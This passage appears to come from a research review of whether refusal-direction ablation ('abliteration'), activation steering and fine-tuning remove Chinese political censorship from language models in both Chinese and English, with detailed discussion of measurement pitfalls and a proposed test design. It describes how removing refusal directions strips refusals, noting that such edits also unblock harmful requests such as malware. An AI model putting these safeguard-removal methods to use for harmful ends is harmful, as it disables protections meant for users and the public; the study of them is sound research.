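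Bolt is a poor test of whether refusals disappear, because the unedited model refused in only one of 243 answers to open questions. But one stock reply depended on language. When Ko asked in Chinese whether Bolt supported Taiwan's independence, the model sometimes replied only that NVIDIA researchers had trained it. It did so in four of six answers before the edit and four of six after, but never in English. Ko did not count this reply as a refusal, though it also avoids the question. The reply may have persisted partly because removal was incomplete in some of Bolt's matrices.

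### Qwen: no refusals, but many official answers

The Qwen pair is more informative. Ko asked both models 27 open questions, three times in each of Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English. The unedited model refused in 26 of its 243 responses. Of these refusals, 23 were among the 27 responses about 1989, with seven of nine refused in each Chinese script and all nine in English. The abliterated model never refused.

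Ko's paper reports the clearest published case of one edit ending political refusals in both Chinese and English. It is not a proper transfer experiment, because the paper does not state the language of the prompts used to compute either edit. The developer who edited the Qwen file had copied the changed matrices from another developer's release, and Ko could not confirm how that other developer had computed them.

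State-aligned answers became less common after the edit but did not disappear. The probability of a "yes" answer to "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" fell from 92% to 77% in Traditional Chinese, from 100% to 98% in Simplified Chinese and from 90% to 80% in English. The phrase "an inalienable part of China" or a close equivalent appeared in 166 of the 243 open answers before the edit and in 115 after it.

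The improvement was larger for statements about 1989. In Traditional Chinese, the unedited model was about as likely to say yes to the statement that the army had fired on civilians as to its denial. After abliteration, the score on this pair was between +0.63 and +0.85 in the three scripts. In Simplified Chinese, however, the edited model still had a 60% probability of saying yes to the claim that the events were a "counter-revolutionary riot", compared with 67% for the claim that they were a peaceful democracy movement. In open answers, it also used Beijing's term "political turmoil" as an ordinary name for the events.

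Almost all the model's replies to the paired statements were already yes or no before the edit, so these gains cannot come simply from unblocking refusals. The edit must have changed which of the two answers the model chose. Ko suggests that Qwen learned its official phrases and its refusals together, so one direction could contribute to both. Numerical precision could also have altered some answers, because the edited file stores 89 of its 144 changed matrices at higher precision than the original. Ko had no version with a random direction removed for comparison.

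The edit helped about as much in Chinese as in English. Over the Taiwan and 1989 pairs together, Qwen's score rose by 0.30 in Traditional Chinese, 0.25 in Simplified Chinese and 0.38 in English, with overlapping margins of error. Because the scores in both Chinese scripts rose by similar amounts, the gap between the scripts on Taiwan remained, at 0.29 before the edit and 0.35 after. A direction can therefore have the same effect in every language without causing the difference between languages.

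Abliteration also changed which script Qwen wrote in. The unedited model answered 42 of 81 Traditional Chinese prompts in Simplified characters, while the abliterated model did so for only 12. Some of the improvement in its open answers to Traditional prompts may be linked to this change.

### An attempt to steer away the gap between scripts

If a direction for refusal can be removed, perhaps one for the script gap can be too. Ko tested this on the abliterated Bolt. For half of the Taiwan pairs, Ko subtracted the average activation on Simplified prompts from the average on Traditional ones. Part of this difference reflects the characters themselves rather than Taiwan, so Ko computed the same difference for the control countries and ablated it from the first one.

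The resulting direction separated Traditional from Simplified prompts well on the other half of the pairs, in every layer Ko recorded between 20 and 80. Adding it to the activations barely changed the answers. At ordinary steering strengths, the score in Simplified Chinese stayed within 0.03 of its starting value of +0.35, and the gap of 0.39 changed by no more than 0.02. At a strength of 100 times the average difference, the model did badly on everything, including the controls, which confirms that the software had applied the direction.

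The model thus represents the script of a question about Taiwan along this direction, but its answer does not seem to depend much on the direction. Ko did not try ablating it, so that could still work. Ko's explanation is that the model learned its views on Taiwan from many passages, whereas refusal is a single trained behaviour. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, 14.5% of the documents mentioning Taiwan in Simplified characters contained typical Beijing vocabulary, compared with 3.9% of those in Traditional characters. This is consistent with Ko's explanation, but the sample is not the training data of either model.

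Steering the position itself worked slightly better. To find a direction for it, Ko appended to each statement the yes or no that took Taiwan's side, then the one that took Beijing's, and averaged the differences in activations. On eight new pairs, adding this direction raised the scores by 0.05 in Traditional Chinese, 0.06 in Simplified Chinese and 0.04 in English. Subtracting it lowered them by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.07, respectively. In Simplified Chinese, the steered model was still more likely than not to say that the Republic of China (Taiwan), as Taiwan's government calls it, was part of the People's Republic.

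Ko also compared versions of this direction from different scripts. It is one of the few political directions with a published comparison between Chinese and English. In layers 37 to 45, the cosine similarity was 0.81 to 0.91 between Traditional Chinese and English, and 0.66 to 0.82 between Traditional and Simplified Chinese. Ablating with an imperfectly aligned direction leaves a fraction 1 − k² of a component in place, where k is the cosine similarity, so a cosine of 0.91 would leave about 17% and a cosine of 0.66 about 56%.

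These similarities came from statements that use the name "Republic of China (Taiwan)", and they depended heavily on that wording. When Ko used only "Taiwan", the cosine between Traditional and Simplified Chinese in layers 39 to 45 fell to between −0.30 and 0.23. It is therefore risky to judge from one set of prompts whether a political direction is the same in two languages. Ko then computed the steering direction from prompts in all three scripts combined, so the experiment did not test whether a direction computed in one language works in another.

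A system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's first message, did far more than any edit. Ko gave the abliterated Qwen four sentences in Traditional Chinese, which said among other things that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state and that Beijing's claims are not facts. The scores on Taiwan rose to +0.97 in Traditional Chinese, +0.95 in Simplified Chinese and +0.93 in English, and the gap between scripts almost vanished. Because the prompt supplies the answers to the test, these scores mostly measure how well the model follows instructions. But they do show that the model can contradict Beijing's position in Simplified Chinese.

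The study covers only two heavily compressed models, one of them American, and two edits by community developers. It also measures something different from factual accuracy. Ko describes the benchmark's view of Taiwan's status as the author's own. Some statements concern facts, such as which government runs Taiwan, but others concern predictions or values, such as who should decide its future. A score below +1 on these does not prove censorship. The results on 1989 are easier to interpret, but they are based on only three pairs.

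### Fine-tuning: the case of R1 1776

Developers can also retrain a model to answer sensitive questions. The best-known example is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American search company Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese political censorship. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had triggered censored responses. It then trained the model on factual answers, but did not fully disclose where the answers came from.

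Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and AI judges to look for evasive or overly sanitised answers. This criterion is better than refusal alone because it can also detect some state-aligned answers. But the page does not break the results down by language. If a tenth of the examples had been in Chinese and the model had evaded half of those, that would have added only five percentage points to the overall evasion rate.

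An outside test suggests that censorship in Chinese may have persisted in R1 1776. BusinessGhana reports that the model refused "a high number" of the 50 requests for criticism of the Chinese government when the developer xlr8harder gave them in Chinese. The report gives no exact number and no figure for the original R1 in Chinese, so the fine-tuning may have reduced these refusals without ending them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the requests, and xlr8harder could not check the translations.

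Xlr8harder called the result a probable "generalization failure", made worse by the scarcity of uncensored political writing in Chinese. On this account, the model learned to answer freely, but this behavior did not transfer fully to Chinese. Since Perplexity's training prompts covered several languages, the model may also have failed to generalize from one task to another. A model that has learned to answer factual questions in Chinese may still refuse to write an essay attacking the government. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many of the training prompts were in Chinese and how many asked for criticism.

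Dolphin refused none of Lin's six remaining Chinese questions. Its developers started from a base model that had never been through Alibaba's post-training, whereas Perplexity had to overwrite censorship that was already there. This could explain why Dolphin did better, but six questions are too few to be confident, and Lin asked for information rather than criticism.

R1 1776 shows that a developer can try to remove censorship in several languages, test the result in several languages, and still release a model that refuses many requests in one of them. It is not evidence about directions, because fine-tuning can change many parts of a model at once.

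### From a shared direction to factual answers

The hope that one edit could end censorship in every language rests on four claims:

1. A model refuses harmful requests through nearly the same direction in Chinese and English.
2. It refuses political questions through that direction too.
3. Removing the direction therefore ends political refusals in both languages.
4. A model that no longer refuses a political question gives the facts.

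There is good evidence that refusals of harmful requests share a direction across languages, at least those in which the model reliably refuses. The experiments that swapped English and Chinese directions found large effects both ways.

Political refusals seem to use the same direction as harm refusals in some models but not in others. Abliterated versions of Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost all or nearly all of their political refusals, although developers usually compute the direction for such edits from harmful and harmless requests. But Qwen3-8B kept many of its political refusals after removal of the harm-refusal direction. An edit that makes a model answer requests for malware may therefore not make it answer questions about Tiananmen.

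Where political refusals use the shared direction, removing it should end them in both languages, and the results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next fit this prediction. If the editor used prompts in only one language, the direction transferred to the other, which would prove that someone with prompts in one language can remove refusals in another. If the editor mixed the two languages, the results show only that a single direction was enough for both. Lin's results fit the prediction less well, since Qwen2 kept perhaps 40% or more of its few Chinese refusals.

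The claim that the model will then give the facts does not follow from the others. A refusal direction need not contain any information about which answer is true. In the simplest case, ablation takes away the refusals and leaves the relative likelihood of all other replies unchanged. The new share of any kind of answer is then

share after = share before / (1 − refusal rate before)

Suppose a model's English replies are 90% refusals, 6% state-aligned and 4% factual, and its Chinese replies are 20% refusals, 72% state-aligned and 8% factual. After ablation, the English replies are 60% state-aligned and 40% factual, and the Chinese replies are 90% state-aligned and 10% factual. The direction has transferred perfectly, and no refusals remain in either language. But state-aligned answers are ten times as common in English as before, and more common in Chinese too.

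Lin's Qwen2 behaved much like this example, but other models did better. Abliteration made Qwen3.8-Flash-Next less likely to accept Beijing's statements in all three scripts. Casademunt and colleagues found fewer false answers from an abliterated Qwen3-32B, though the developer had also lightly retrained that model. In such models, the refusal direction may also encode part of the official account. However, a refusal direction shared across languages does not predict this benefit, and both models still gave some official or false answers after the edit.

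A political direction might do better, because it could control the official account as well as the refusals. To work in a second language, it would have to point roughly the same way in both languages and control what the model says in the target language. Nobody seems to have tested both conditions in a Chinese-developed model. Frank tested removing only unrelated directions in Chinese. Researchers also can't borrow a political direction from another model. When Frank applied the one from Qwen3-8B to GLM-4, the number of refused prompts only fell from five to four out of 48.

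Ko's experiment with Bolt suggests that the second condition may be harder to meet. The direction for taking Taiwan's side was similar in Chinese and English, at least with one choice of wording, but adding it changed the scores by only about 0.05 in any of the three scripts.

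## How can one tell whether censorship is gone in the second language?

Censorship is gone in the second language if the edited model now states facts in that language that it previously knew but withheld. A drop in refusals is not enough to show this. Even a count of factual answers can mislead, because small question sets, unreliable judges and translation can each create a false difference between Chinese and English or hide a real one.

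### Too few questions

In Frank's test, GLM-Z1 refused three of 16 Chinese questions, or 18.8%. If the 16 are a random sample of the questions Frank could have asked, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 43%. The model refused none of the 16 equally harsh English questions. But if it were equally likely to refuse in either language, three refusals among 32 answers would all be in Chinese about 11% of the time:

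(16 × 15 × 14) / (32 × 31 × 30) ≈ 0.11

Three other models showed the same tendency, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But all four answered the same 16 questions, so a few oddly worded ones could have affected all the results.

With 572 prompts, the interval is much narrower. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, a compliance rate of 72.2% has an interval of 68.4% to 76.1%. Asking the same 16 questions a hundred times each would measure precisely how often the model refuses those 16, but not how often it refuses other questions on the same subjects.

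Frank's screen of 46 hosted models shows how unstable small tests can be. Frank compared how often each model censored sensitive questions and their Western parallels, first with eight of each and then with 32. The gap for Kimi K2 fell from 88 percentage points to 9, and for one version of DeepSeek V3 from 75 to −3, where a negative gap means that the model censored the Western questions more. The gap for Baidu's ERNIE rose from −50 to 74.

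Frank attributes these swings to noise, since one changed answer in eight moves a rate by 12.5 percentage points, but noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If Kimi K2 really censored 9% of the sensitive questions and none of the parallels, it would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of censoring at least seven out of eight. The choice of questions, the scoring or the hosted service probably differed too.

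Estimating a direction reliably also requires enough prompts. Frank computed one refusal direction from eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and later another from 120 pairs. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.19 to 0.44. In Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the political direction fell from 0.83 to 0.06 when Frank used the larger set. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

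Someone who computes a Chinese direction and an English direction from eight pairs each could find a low cosine between them and wrongly conclude that the languages differ. To check, researchers can split the English prompts in half and compute a direction from each half. If the two English directions are no more alike than the English and Chinese ones, the low cosine is not evidence that the languages differ.

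### Judges and keyword rules

AI judges and people can classify censorship differently. Frank had a human and several AI models classify 96 answers from edited models. The human labelled 16% of them evasive, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 32% and Google's Gemini 45%. The human agreed with only 14 of Gemini's 43 evasive labels, and rated about half of the other 29 answers partly factual and about a fifth accurate. A Gemini judge also graded the state alignment of the Chinese replies in Frank's study, so those grades may be too high.

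AI judges can also undercount state-aligned replies. The one Yang and colleagues used on image descriptions missed more than half of those that experts found, so no single correction would fix both studies.

An error that affects both languages equally does not create a gap, but one that differs between them can. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of answers are state-aligned in each language and a judge catches 90% of those. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other English answers and 30% of the other Chinese ones, it reports

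English: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26%

Chinese: 0.9 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 42%

The 16-point gap comes entirely from the judge.

There is evidence that AI judges' ratings depend on the language of the answer, though it does not specifically concern Chinese political answers. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six AI judges the same answers in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. They measured each judge's consistency across the six languages with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On answers to violent and other plainly harmful requests, alpha ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for whether the answer was a refusal, but from 0.02 to 0.80 for whether it was culturally sensitive. Judging state alignment is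 probably more like judging cultural sensitivity, because it depends on framing and on what an answer omits.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a broader test by Fu and Liu, in which five judges across 25 languages reached an average agreement of only about 0.3 on a similar scale. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists some multilingual studies that never compared their judge with human raters or did not report its reliability in each language.

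The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of whether a judge labels refusals consistently across languages. On requests for financial and similar advice, two of the judges that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested gave matching refusal labels across languages 99.89% of the time, yet their alpha was 0.00. Almost every label was "no", so matches were nearly guaranteed. The same would happen after a successful ablation, when hardly any refusals remain.

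Human raters are not always reliable either. Two raters agreed almost perfectly on evasion in Frank's 96 answers from edited models, with a kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.93. On evasion in the 128 Chinese replies, kappa was only 0.40. The two sets came from different experiments, so language may not be the reason for the lower agreement.

Keyword rules fail in a more predictable way, because they don't distinguish between asserting a claim, attributing it to someone else and denying it. Ko applied the rules of two Taiwan benchmarks, one of them Ko's own, to the answers from the abliteration study. An answer failed if it contained a phrase such as "Taiwan is part of China", unless it also contained a listed phrase attributing the claim to Beijing. One answer attributed the claim to the Chinese government but failed because one extra character kept it from matching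 the list. Sixteen answers failed only because they denied the claim, since the Chinese for "Taiwan is not part of the PRC", for example, contains one of the forbidden phrases.

The rules worked well on the unedited Qwen model, where 206 of the 211 failed answers asserted Beijing's position. After abliteration, 167 answers failed, but 49 of them did not assert it. Failures therefore fell by 44, while failed answers that asserted the position fell by 88, from 206 to 118. The rules missed half of the improvement because the edited model more often reported or denied the claim instead of making it. In Bolt, which was less aligned with Beijing to begin with, most failed answers were failed wrongly, both before the edit (64 of 89) and after it (68 of 93). One coder, an AI assistant with a written codebook, classified the answers, and no second rater checked them.

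### Translation and script

Wang and colleagues translated every reply into English before a classifier scored it. This lets researchers use one classifier for all languages, and it probably works well for refusals, since "I can't help with that" is hard to mistranslate. It is riskier for state-aligned answers, whose slant can depend on a single term. A translator who turned "political turmoil", Beijing's name for the events of 1989, into the more familiar "Tiananmen Square massacre" would make a state-aligned answer look critical. Raters who read the original reply avoid this problem.

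Translating the questions can have the same effect. Pan and Xu wrote their questions in Chinese and translated them into English. One question refers to the "June Fourth Incident" in Chinese and the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. Another refers to the "Republic of China" in Chinese and "Taiwan" in English. Each version uses a name familiar in its language, but the names carry different political meanings.

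The wording of the test statements can affect scores more than the edit being tested. Ko reworded the Taiwan statements, replacing "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and naming the People's Republic in full. This raised the scores of the two unedited and two abliterated models by 0.10 to 0.33, depending on the model and script. Abliteration had raised Bolt's scores by at most 0.06.

A literal translation keeps the political connotations of the original but may produce a phrase that few native speakers would use. To measure how the choice of translation affects the results, researchers can write half of the questions first in Chinese and half first in English, then translate each one twice, once with the usual name in the other language and once literally. If a gap between the languages appears only with the usual names, the names explain it.

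Ko's comparison of the two Chinese scripts involved no translation, because a program only converted the characters. Bolt's scores on Taiwan differed about as much between Simplified and Traditional Chinese as between Simplified Chinese and English. Faulty translation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Bolt's gap between Simplified Chinese and English.

The conversion is a limited control because it changes characters but not vocabulary. The Taiwanese word for "internet", 網路, becomes 网路, while a mainland writer would normally use 网络. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the script, not of writing like someone from mainland China. It also cannot replace a comparison with English.

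### Testing each direction in both languages

For a direct test, researchers would first pair each of several hundred sensitive questions with a neutral question of the same form and write every pair in both Chinese and English. They would then compute one political direction from the Chinese versions and another from the English versions. Wang and colleagues selected their prompts separately in each language, so their Chinese and English directions came partly from different requests.

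The researchers would use a separate set of questions to choose the layer, and keep whole subjects out of both sets for the final test. A direction computed from questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong, for example, would have to work on questions about Tibet. They would then ablate each direction while the model answered in each language:

| Ablated direction | English questions | Chinese questions |
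|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | Starting point |
| English political direction | Effect in its own language | Transfer |
| Chinese political direction | Transfer | Effect in its own language |
| Control directions | Side effects of editing | Side effects of editing |

Ivanova used this kind of grid to study refusals of harmful requests in four languages. The own-language results are needed to interpret the others. If the English direction fails on Chinese questions but the Chinese direction works on them, the English direction does not transfer to Chinese. If both fail, the model's censorship in Chinese may not depend on a single direction. Plain ablation is the fairest edit for this test because it has no strength setting that could be tuned on one language.

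Suitable control directions include a random one and the difference between two unrelated subjects, such as food and technology. They show how much the answers change when the edit has nothing to do with politics. In one of Frank's control tests, removing a direction for sentiment raised the number of prompts that Phi-4-mini refused from three to seven out of 48.

Raters who are fluent in the language of each reply and don't know which edit produced it would label it as a refusal, a state-aligned answer or a factual answer. They would also need a separate label for invented events and incoherent text, so that they don't count an answer describing Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen as state-aligned or factual. A list of established facts for each question, like the one Casademunt and colleagues used, would make the labels depend less on a rater's politics.

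The test also has to establish that the model has the relevant knowledge in each language, because ablation can only uncover knowledge the model already has. Researchers could put truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real question, or have the base model continue a neutral text. They would have to do this in both Chinese and English, since a model may be able to produce a fact in only one of them. Passing the check shows that the model has the knowledge, but failing it is weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because censorship may still be blocking the answer.

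### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose researchers ablate the English direction and test the model on 100 questions in each language. The figures are invented. Each cell lists the number of refusals, state-aligned answers and factual answers, in that order.

| Language of the questions | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 / 30 / 30 | 2 / 55 / 43 |
| Chinese | 20 / 70 / 10 | 1 / 88 / 11 |

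Refusals fall by 95% in both languages, from 40 to 2 in English and from 20 to 1 in Chinese. The normalised effect is therefore 0.95 in each, and counting only refusals would make the transfer look almost perfect. But factual answers rise by 13 points in English and by only 1 in Chinese. State-aligned answers rise by 25 points in English and 18 in Chinese, so in Chinese they replace nearly all the lost refusals.

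Even the English gain does not show that the edit made the model more inclined to give facts. If ablation had only removed refusals, the number of factual answers would have been

English: 30 × 98/60 = 49

Chinese: 10 × 99/80 ≈ 12

The observed numbers, 43 and 11, are slightly lower. English gained more mainly because it started with more refusals and a larger share of its other answers gave facts.

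Whether the gains could be due to chance depends on what happened to each question. If 13 English answers became factual and none stopped being factual, the probability of so one-sided a result by chance is

2 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.0002

If 20 answers became factual and seven stopped being so, the net gain is still 13, but the probability is about 0.02. Researchers should therefore publish the label for each question as well as the totals. The one-point gain in Chinese is indistinguishable from no change.

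Ablating the Chinese direction would help explain that small gain. If this raised the number of factual answers in Chinese to 40, for example, it would show that the model can give the facts in Chinese and that ablating the English direction had not removed what suppressed them. If the number were again only 11, the official account might not depend on either direction, or the model might not know the facts in Chinese.

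The knowledge check could distinguish between these last two explanations. The model gave factual answers to 11 of the Chinese questions. If it had produced the facts for 80 of those questions in the knowledge check, at least 69 of its answers would still be censored. If it had done so for only 12, the 11 factual answers might be nearly all that any edit could recover.
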